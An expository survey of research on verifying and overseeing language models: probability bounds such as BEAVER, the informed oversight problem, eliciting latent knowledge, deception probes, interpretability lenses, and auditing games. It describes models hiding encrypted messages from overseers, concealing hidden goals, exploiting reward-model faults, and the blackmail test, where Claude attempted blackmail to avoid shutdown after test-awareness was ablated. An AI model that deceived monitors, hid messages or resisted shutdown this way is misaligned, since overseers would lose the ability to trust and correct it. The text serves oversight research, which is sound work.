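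A proof about a language model would also have to cover an enormous number of prompts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier with access only to a model's outputs may need to test every string up to the permitted length. They propose translating the model into a *weighted automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. Algorithms for checking such machines already exist.

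Their translation covers a transformer with one layer. They rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps two running totals. The published version mistakenly divides by one of these totals twice, which can be corrected by leaving out the second division. They then build a table of the model's outputs for every pair of strings up to a chosen length, and approximate the table with a small automaton. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of only two tokens, the table would have about 10²⁰ entries. The method therefore faces the same combinatorial explosion it was meant to avoid, unless someone can restrict the strings or the vocabulary.

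### Bounding the responses to one prompt

A more modest aim is to fix the prompt and bound the probability of an acceptable response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by searching over possible responses. The search requires the model's next-token probabilities and a *checker*, a deterministic program that accepts or rejects each complete response.

The search keeps a tree of partial responses. The probability of each one is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable response, partial or complete, that it has not yet resolved. If the response is partial, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token and adds those continuations to the tree. If it is complete, the checker evaluates it.

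Suppose the prompt asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, and the checker rejects any response that begins with "Yes". A search might go as follows:

1. The first run of the model gives "No" a probability of 0.80 and "Yes" 0.10. All other openings share the remaining 0.10. The probability of an acceptable response could still be anything from 0 to 1.
2. BEAVER extends "No". The response ends there with probability 0.70 and continues with probability 0.10, spread over many possible next words. The checker accepts the complete response "No", so the lower bound rises to 0.70.
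3. BEAVER extends "Yes". The response ends there with probability 0.05 and continues with probability 0.05. The checker rejects the complete response "Yes", so the upper bound falls to 0.95.

At this point, BEAVER has found 0.70 of the probability acceptable and 0.05 unacceptable, and 0.25 remains unexplored. The true value therefore lies between 0.70, if everything unexplored is unacceptable, and 0.95, if it is all acceptable. These bounds hold with certainty for this prompt and checker, and a user can stop the search at any time.

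Extending the most probable partial response first is the most efficient way to resolve everything above a chosen probability. A continuation can't be more probable than the partial response it extends, so any method must extend every partial response above that probability, and BEAVER extends only those.

The team tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the table, a prompt is "risky" if the model's probability of an acceptable response is certainly below 90%, and "safe" if it is certainly at least 90%.

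| Model | Average bounds, toxicity | Risky / safe / undecided, toxicity | Risky / safe / undecided, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68–91% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3–32% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4–39% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57–79% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–24% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

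BEAVER runs the model instead of reasoning about its weights, so the model's size matters much less than in ordinary verification. Checking a prompt took about two minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky toxicity prompts as a sampling method. But that method only adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, without counting how often bad ones occur. A simple statistical test would do much better. If only three of ten sampled responses are acceptable, the chance of a result that bad from a model with 90% acceptable responses is below one in 100,000. BEAVER's real advantage over sampling is that its verdict does not depend on chance.

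Its bounds are also too wide to rule out rare failures. On the toxicity prompts, they left between 21% and 39% of the probability unresolved on average, because a great many unlikely responses add up. Even a "safe" prompt may produce a bad response one time in ten. The tests limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and the tree grows quickly with length. The bounds also assume that software samples tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities.

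BEAVER's results are only as accurate as the checker that judges the responses. The checker was a learned classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 for toxicity, a set of pattern-matching rules for code, and a list of 3,294 email addresses for privacy. If the classifier misjudges a response, BEAVER will count it wrongly, however precise its calculation is.

To draw conclusions about more than single prompts, the team treated their 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection. They conclude with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in that collection are risky. Unlike BEAVER's results for single prompts, this result is statistically uncertain, and it applies only to that collection of hostile prompts.

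They also used BEAVER to check whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. They sampled reasoning from two models, kept the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the checker, and bounded the probability that the final answer would pass too. The answer was risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, and someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

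### Outputs too rare to sample

When a model almost always behaves well, a tester may want to know whether a bad response is possible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of responses for harmful ones. They compare the model's activations on example harmful and harmless responses to find a harmful direction, then first explore probable branches whose activations point that way. Whenever a checker flags a partial response, they add its probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the probability of harm. It stays valid even if the activations guide the search poorly, because poor guidance only makes the search miss more harmful responses.

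In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so the standard statistical method put the probability of one between 0 and 5.2%, with 95% confidence. With the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the guided search proved that this probability was at least about four in ten million. In another test, the team found an unlikely token that regularly led to harmful responses and that sampling would almost never have revealed.

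The lower bound proves that the model can fail, but the true probability of failure could be 100,000 times higher than the bound. This method can never prove that a prompt is safe, whereas BEAVER can show that acceptable responses have at least a certain probability. Nazeri and colleagues also used simple checkers, such as a list of three forbidden terms, and a response can contain a listed term while providing little useful information.

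The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies a different source of rare failures, the choice of prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton take a precisely defined distribution of inputs and ask how often a small transformer would rank a particular unlikely token highest. They compare two approaches:

- *Importance sampling* looks for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for the biased search, as Uesato and colleagues did with simulated drivers.
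- *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses the spread of its internal values to predict events outside the sample. For example, suppose the token's score is on average 10 below the highest score, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a bell curve, the token comes out on top when the gap is five standard deviations from its average, which happens about three times in ten million.

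Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other approach in tests, and both beat ordinary sampling. ARC plans to train models to lower such estimates, which would extend adversarial training to failures that no adversary has found.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come with no guarantee. In the bell-curve example, testing a few thousand ordinary inputs cannot confirm that the curve keeps its shape five standard deviations out. The system that fails only when shown the factors of a 600-digit number would give ordinary scores on ordinary inputs, so a curve fitted to those scores would not reveal the failure. To detect it, an estimator would have to use the mechanism in the weights that checks for the factors.

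## The informed oversight problem

When no formula defines failure, an overseer has to judge whether an action is a failure. But the overseer can miss a bad action because the system that produced it had information the overseer lacks.

Christiano posed the *informed oversight problem* in 2016. Agent A receives an input and produces an action. Agent B, the overseer, rewards the action, and training changes A so that it earns more reward. The goal is for A to choose the best action it can, judged by B's preferences. Even if B is more capable than A, A may have information about how it produced the action that B cannot recover from the action itself, so a bad action can earn a high reward. In this literature, a system "knows" something if its computation contains the information and uses it.

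### What the overseer's score must satisfy

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopaedia entry, gives a more formal version. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y and B(y) the reward B gives it. B(y) has to be an *efficient estimate* of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot use anything it knows to predict whether the reward is too high or too low. For every action y open to A,

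E[B(y) | what A knows] = E[U(y) | what A knows].

If this holds, the action with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value, so A earns the most reward by doing what B wants.

B can satisfy this condition and still make mistakes, as long as A cannot predict them. But suppose A can either paint an original picture worth 0.6, which B scores correctly, or copy a picture. The copy is worth 0, but B mistakes it for an original and scores it 0.9. Because A knows the picture is a copy, it can predict B's error, and training will favour copying.

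### What A knows and B cannot check

Plagiarism was Christiano's example. If A is supposed to produce original art, it may know which picture it copied, while B would have to search through every existing picture to find the source. B could inspect the record if A looked up pictures in an external memory, but there is no such record if A's weights have memorised them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that copies a novel and disguises it with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the copying, though a person who compared the two books would spot it easily. Even a judge much more intelligent than the system could miss it, because copying a book is easier than finding out which book was copied.

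Another example is a partial Sudoku solution. A solves a puzzle that has many solutions but hands over only some of the numbers, which are valuable only if they belong to a full solution. B can't confirm that they do just by checking the rules, because a partly filled grid can obey every rule so far and still be impossible to complete. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions B finds will not match A's numbers. The example needs a much larger grid than a newspaper puzzle, because a computer could quickly check whether a grid that small can be completed.

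In a third case, A generates pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A is not sending messages to a third party, C. The last binary digit of each colour value hardly affects how a picture looks, and in a picture with no hidden message these digits are random. A can encrypt a message with C's public key and store the result in those digits. C can decrypt it with the matching private key, but to anyone without that key the digits look random. A knows whether it hid a message, but B cannot tell, however intelligent it is, so B has to give pictures with and without messages the same score.

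The last two examples in jessicat's entry use a *one-way function* O, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In one version, B wants a string y that equals O(111x) for some string x, where 111x is x with three 1s in front. A picks x and computes y, but B sees only y. If x has 100 binary digits, a computer trying a billion billion values a second would take about 40,000 years to try them all. In the other version, B wants a y that does *not* come from any short x. A should choose y at random, but B cannot tell whether A did this or secretly computed y from a short x.

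### Asking A for evidence

A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, pointed out that A can sometimes prove its action is good by showing B the rest of the Sudoku solution, or the x that produces y, which B can check quickly. A has a strong incentive to do so. But no short proof can show that a picture contains no message or that a string is random. In these cases, a short proof can only show that the action was bad, and A loses reward by supplying it. The commenter expected realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, so B needs a way to obtain the unfavourable ones.

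Christiano proposed training A to produce a report with each action. A's reward would be the sum of B's evaluation and a measure of how informative the report is. If A writes a story, the report might list the works the story copies. Taylor and colleagues object that nobody knows what form the report should take in general. A list of sources would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message, and B may not have thought of everything A could do wrong.

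Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two parts of the reward conflict when a good explanation lowers B's evaluation. Suppose an original story earns 0.6 and has no sources to report. A copied story earns 0.9 if A conceals the copying. If A admits it, the story earns 0 plus a bonus for the informative report. A does best by copying and concealing it if the bonus is 0.5, and by copying and admitting it if the bonus is 1. Whatever the size of the bonus, the original story is never the best choice, because concealed copying earns more. The commenter on Arbital's page warned of the same effect, that A would choose actions because they give it a lot to report.

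B could instead look at how A reached its action. jessicat notes that this would let B use all the information A has, but only if B understands something about how A's thinking is organised. A method that worked for almost any kind of system would be better. For the random strings, B could reward A for choosing them by a provably random procedure, but jessicat doubts that this would help with very different problems.

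### Rare checks and large penalties

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a way to deter forbidden actions that B will rarely catch. B needs a check that detects each forbidden action with some probability above zero, however small. When the check detects one, B imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

Suppose a forbidden action earns A a reward of 1 and B catches it 1% of the time. If A receives a penalty of P when caught, its expected reward is 1 − 0.01P, which is negative when P is above 100. If A also loses the original reward when caught, P only has to be above 99. In both cases, a penalty above the threshold means A does better by taking a safe action with zero reward.

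B can detect plagiarism by comparing each essay with a random selection of books. If the library holds a million books and B checks 100 of them, it has a one in 10,000 chance of picking the book A copied, so a penalty will deter A only if it is more than 10,000 times what A gains by copying.

The proposal assumes that B can define a set of clues that always includes at least one that would expose the offence. If A copied from a library book, the books in the library are such a set. For deception in general, Saunders suggests using places in A's memory, or every possible text up to some length, as the clues. He warns that some of those texts might convince B that safe actions are forbidden.

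A must also understand the reward scheme. In the example where y should be random, B could guess a 100-digit x and check whether it produces y, but would succeed only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A penalty above 10³⁰ would be large enough in theory, but in practice B would never impose it during training. A system that learns only from the rewards it receives would therefore not learn to avoid the penalty.

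The scheme can also make A too cautious if A is unsure whether an action is forbidden. For example, an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble several existing books by accident than one on an obscure blog post. Each resemblance raises the chance of a penalty, so A may write about the blog post even if B would value the Shakespeare essay more. A also benefits from choosing actions that B would struggle to recognise as forbidden. Saunders would correct both effects by basing the penalty on the chance of detecting each action, so that the expected penalty depends only on how likely the action is to be forbidden. B will seldom know the chance of detection. Using a low estimate would still deter actions that A knows are forbidden, but would remove only some of the excess caution.

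### An overseer that knows everything A knows

Christiano's preferred remedy is to build B by amplification, using many calls to a weaker model. He later specified that B must know everything A knows, and that being more capable than A overall is not enough.

His later example is an AI system that defends a computer network and earns a high reward when its owner concludes that there was no attack. The system can earn this reward by stopping attacks, or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. B can't solve this problem just by watching the same network traffic as the system. A string of bits can look harmless and still do great damage, so B has to understand what the system understands about those bits.

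If B meets this requirement and A chooses one action over another, B must have judged the chosen action to be better. B has all of A's knowledge, so that knowledge gives no one a reason to overrule B.

It is hard to ensure that B meets the requirement, because A gains its knowledge through gradient descent, which gradually adjusts A's weights. B can study the same training data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that B would find everything A had learned by reasoning explicitly about that data.

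Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, asked whether B would have to reverse-engineer the whole model, which might make the method too slow to compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that B needs only the knowledge contained in the model, which is less than a full understanding of how it works. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Fitting the line is much easier than designing it by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

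Christiano also allowed B to trust a process because its answers have been right before, as one might trust a mathematician whose guesses keep turning out to be provable. This fails if the process gives true answers to win trust that it will later exploit. Wei Dai worried that a good record might support "this process is right wherever I can check" almost as strongly as "this process is right". Christiano questioned whether the two were so evenly supported, and argued that errors in the cases B can't check would be catastrophic only if the process was actively trying to cause harm.

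### Is this the same as worst-case reliability?

Wei Dai's simpler remedy for the network example was for B to give a low reward to any action it did not understand, and to have A explain each action. Worst-case techniques such as adversarial training would then deal with any harmful goals A had developed. If that worked, informed oversight might be only part of the worst-case problem.

Christiano disagreed, because B needs A's knowledge for ordinary rewards too. When A is trained with rewards, a bad action that looks good to B earns a high reward even on typical inputs, and A learns to repeat it. This problem does not arise if A instead learns by imitating a trusted overseer, but B would still need informed oversight to make A reliable when A does sophisticated reasoning of its own. Christiano divides the alignment problem into judging actions well enough to train a system and avoiding catastrophes,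 and informed oversight therefore matters for both.

He also thought that rejecting every action B could not understand would make the system less useful than its competitors, because A would have no incentive to use knowledge that B lacked. Wei Dai asked whether an expensive overseer would cause the same disadvantage. Christiano answered that an overseer ten times as expensive to run as A is affordable if it judges fewer than one in ten of A's actions.

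Wei Dai also raised the concern that a person with an imperfect attack detector might try many defences and keep one that merely stopped the detector from working. If so, people who make all their own decisions can run into the same problem when they rely on what has seemed to work.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report what it knows. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the view from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

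Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The predicted video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the fake or the tampering into account, so it has the information people need.

The team therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge. It could learn either of two methods:

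- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers accordingly.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, where people know what happened, so they get the same loss. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes. When the system later finds a way to fool people, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

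Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a single plausible case in which it would fail. In such a case, the reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a simple question that it understands and whose right answer it knows. They start by improving the training data:

1. *Let a person operate the vault and label the result.* Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The operator uses number 9, while someone watching considers only 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher now gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks all 100, still passes. It will miss an attack based on physics that people do not understand.
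2. *Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding.* Amplification belongs here, along with debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The team assume that these methods work as intended. Even so, gradient descent may find some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. It may cost far more to train a model that explains why a protein folds as it does than one that only predicts its shape. The predictor could then know things that people and their assistants do not.
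3. *Use machine learning to find the best model of the world for people to adopt.* The best model might have no place for ideas such as "diamond" or "robber", and people would not know how to use it to answer their questions.

The second failure is a serious problem for an overseer built by amplification, because it can occur even if every assistant is honest. The team do not claim it is likely, but they want a method that works whatever the predictor learns and adds little to the compute needed to train it.

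They then consider ways to favour the direct translator when both methods fit the data. One idea, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a convincing fake, while a human simulator gives the same answer for both. But a reporter can also vary its answers by adding randomness, which doesn't make it more truthful. Christiano and colleagues conclude that none of the strategies they describe is enough in the worst case, though they thought many promising approaches remained untried.

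### When an AI system can leave the decision to a person

Differences in knowledge matter even when an AI system wants exactly what its overseer wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) study an AI assistant that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. The assistant and the person receive the same payoff. In an earlier version of the game, the person knew everything the assistant knew, and the assistant could always wait without losing anything.

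In one of their examples, the assistant writes code to delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
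| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. On version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so the person stops it. On version 2.0, it yields +2 on average, so the person approves it. The overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant immediately runs code written for version 1.0 and waits only when it has written code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So under the best policy the assistant sometimes bypasses the person, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational.

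Garber and colleagues prove that this need not happen if the assistant's observations are *redundant*, meaning they add no information about the situation beyond what the person has already observed. In that case, the assistant always waits under at least one optimal policy. The same holds if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. In the example, it would only have to say which code it wrote. The person could then run the code only when it matched the system, which would give an average of 2.

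Giving the person more information cannot lower the best achievable payoff, but it can make the assistant wait less often. Limited communication can also make the assistant wait less often. The guarantee holds when the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, but a partial improvement may not bring the game closer to that guarantee.

The game also assumes that asking the person does not lower either player's payoff. The assistant has no reason to mislead the person, because both receive the same payoff. In Christiano's problem, A seeks a high reward from B, so B cannot simply trust what A says it knows.

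### A looser use of the term

"Informed oversight" can also mean oversight by people who know something about a system's internals. An engineer who examines which parts of an image affected a classifier's decision is better informed than one who sees only the label. Taylor and colleagues review tools of this kind because the tools could help an overseer assess a system's reasons as well as its decisions. However, they write that such work had not yet dealt with highly capable systems that might manipulate their overseers.

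The technical meaning is much stricter. An overseer who can read many facts from a model's internals but misses the one that makes an action bad is informed only in the looser sense. Taylor and colleagues also distinguish the problem from *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems when human feedback is expensive. Cheaper feedback would let B inspect more cat pictures, but B still could not tell which contained messages.

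## Giving the overseer access to a model's internals

A model's answers may leave out what an overseer needs to know, but anyone with the weights can record the model's activations. In current language models, most of the information in these activations passes through the *residual stream*, a long list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Single numbers in the list rarely have an obvious meaning, so overseers need tools to interpret them.

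### Probes

An overseer who knows what to look for can start by training a *probe* to read one property from the activations. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token, w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −0.5) and b is −1, the total is 1.5 and p is 0.82.

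To train a probe for deception, developers run the model on honest and deceptive examples, record h for each, and label the deceptive ones y = 1 and the honest ones y = 0. The loss is −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0, so the score of 0.82 gives a loss of 0.20 on a deceptive example and 1.70 on an honest one. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h. Each training step leaves the model unchanged and subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from w, which raises the scores of deceptive examples and lowers those of honest ones.

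Developers then need a threshold for raising an alarm. They can score known harmless cases and pick the value that only 1% of those cases exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Researchers also report the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

A low false-alarm rate can still be too high when bad cases are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad cases with 1% false alarms, and 1 case in 10,000 is bad. In a million cases, the probe flags 95 of the 100 bad ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999, which is about 105 false alarms for each true one. Developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% to get roughly one false alarm for each true one.

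A further check on the flagged cases helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. Cunningham and colleagues' defence against misuse works this way and flags only 0.05% of traffic. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at least four in five of those flags would still be false.

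### How well probes detect deception

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of deception probes so far. They collected 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier, and trained probes on them. Their more elaborate probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

They then used the probes to monitor AI agents. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden harmful one. After each action, the team inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores.

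On one set of 700 runs, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, a probe's detection rate for steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a text monitor's. The probe also takes far less compute to run.

The probe had one advantage over the text monitors, which could not see the instruction to sabotage, because that instruction affected the activations. Detecting the instruction would not have been enough, though, since steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless. The team also set each threshold on the test data, so the 1% false alarm rate may not hold elsewhere. That rate is per step, so if errors were independent, an honest task of 50 steps would set off at least one false alarm 39% of the time.

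Probes have a clearer advantage when the text alone cannot show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known fault. Each pursued a hidden goal and denied it when asked. Another model could truthfully give the same denial, so reading it doesn't show whether it is a lie. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. However, the team did about as well by asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe.

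A probe can also fail completely in a new setting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites probes that reached an AUROC of 96% to 99.9% on kinds of deception absent from their training data. But it also cites an average AUROC of 37.6% across four models when probes were tested outside their training domain, after further reinforcement learning that never targeted the probe. An AUROC below 50% means the probe tends to score honest cases higher than deceptive ones.

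The probes in that paper probably failed because they were trained only on contexts where the model answers truthfully. In those contexts, the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one, just as a reporter could learn to be a direct translator or a human simulator. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 100% at the final layer, where probes trained only on truthful contexts scored near zero. The information was still in the activations, but the probes trained only on truthful contexts misread it.

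Deception may also have no single internal signature. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deception, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated the process with new probes. They found about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A probe that relies on a few of these could miss a lie that shows up in the others. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but exceeded 90% accuracy on some larger ones.

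### Sparse features

A probe finds only what its developers thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* instead breaks activations into many candidate properties, called features, without any labels. It computes

f = ReLU(Wh + c) and ĥ = Df + d,

where f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than h, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training adjusts W, D, c and d to lower ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second pushes most features to zero, so that each activation is a sum of only a few. People or language models then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label.

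Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, show how this can reveal an unexpected connection. Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, which scores replies in place of people. The team trained a model to exploit supposed faults in such reward models:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 faults, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
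2. They trained it to prefer replies that exploit these faults. It then also exploited five faults that they had left out of this stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim.
3. They trained it to hide the aim under questioning. Automated questioning then got almost no confessions.

One feature was active when the model added a decimal place, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. The text of the replies doesn't link these habits, but the shared feature suggests that the model treats them as one thing.

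An auditor could still have overlooked this feature. In the original model it mostly responds to technical text, including chemistry, so its usual label would have given little reason for suspicion. The team do not know whether it would have led anyone to the hidden aim. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and no feature represents the part they fail to reconstruct.

### Interventions

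Probes and features show that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers change the activations and watch the behaviour. If v is the direction for a concept, they can *steer* the model by adding a multiple of v to h, or *ablate* the concept by removing the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h / v · v) v.

Removing the component of h = (3, 1) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). If the model's behaviour then changes, the concept probably helped to cause the original behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may have the same information along other directions, which is plausible if deception is represented along as many as 100.

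Interventions can also make a model behave in ways it otherwise would not. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) took models with hidden faults and steered them towards honesty. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and an automated investigator that relied on these confessions followed false leads.

### Turning activations into text

Other methods describe activations in words, which suits an overseer who has no hypothesis yet. The simplest is the *logit lens*. A language model's last step converts the final residual stream into a score for every token, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer. It works poorly in early layers because later layers may change how the model represents a concept.

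Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in h alters the final residual stream at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers J, and compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

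Here norm rescales the result, W converts it to token scores as the model itself does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the later layers swap the two entries of h, and W maps the first entry to "cat" and the second to "dog". For h = (1, 0), the logit lens gives "cat", but the J-lens gives "dog", which is the word this activation would promote.

To test whether the words affect the model's output, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered, and when they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the representations of many concepts into the part that a few J-lens words can express, which they call the *J-space*, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping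 the rest, even though the rest made up about 93% of the representation.

The J-lens therefore reads the small part of the activations that the model can put into words. A model can use information that never appears in that part. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for the part of speech. Anthropic reports that Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when the J-space was suppressed. The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, unless researchers extend the method.

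An *activation oracle* avoids this last limit by answering in ordinary sentences. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers are easier to read than a list of words, but they come from a second learned system, which can be wrong.

### The blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues read Claude's internals and intervened on them in a well-known test. In the test, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", then "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

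The team ablated 28 tokens related to tests and fiction and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before the ablation.

This is strong evidence that recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour. An auditor who saw only the original 180 runs would have estimated, by the rule of three, that a model that believed the situation was real would resort to blackmail less than about 2% of the time. The intervention could also have affected other reasoning, because the list of removed items included "fals", the start of words like "false". In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

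### Auditing games

To test whether such tools help people find faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an *auditing game* with the original version of the model that exploits faults in reward models. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim, and three identified it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth had neither. The game shows that greater access helped, but it does not separate the benefit of access to the internals from that of access to the data.

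Some methods that don't need access to internals also worked on this model. It had learned not to reveal its secret when answering as an assistant, so the researchers had it continue a third-person description of an assistant instead. In 11.4% of samples, the continuation revealed something about the faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that this method hardly ever worked on the 2025 copy of the model.

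People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that can play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In a single run, it found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so it may do worse on other games.

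*AuditBench* is a much broader test, and methods that use internals did less well on it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

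With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised success to 58.0% without using the target's internals. How much internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They taught some targets the behaviour with documents that described it and others with demonstrations. They then trained all the targets not to confess, either on examples of good concealment or with a method that also penalised confessions.

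| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Effect of internal tools on success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | up 6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples | roughly none |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | down 3.8 points |

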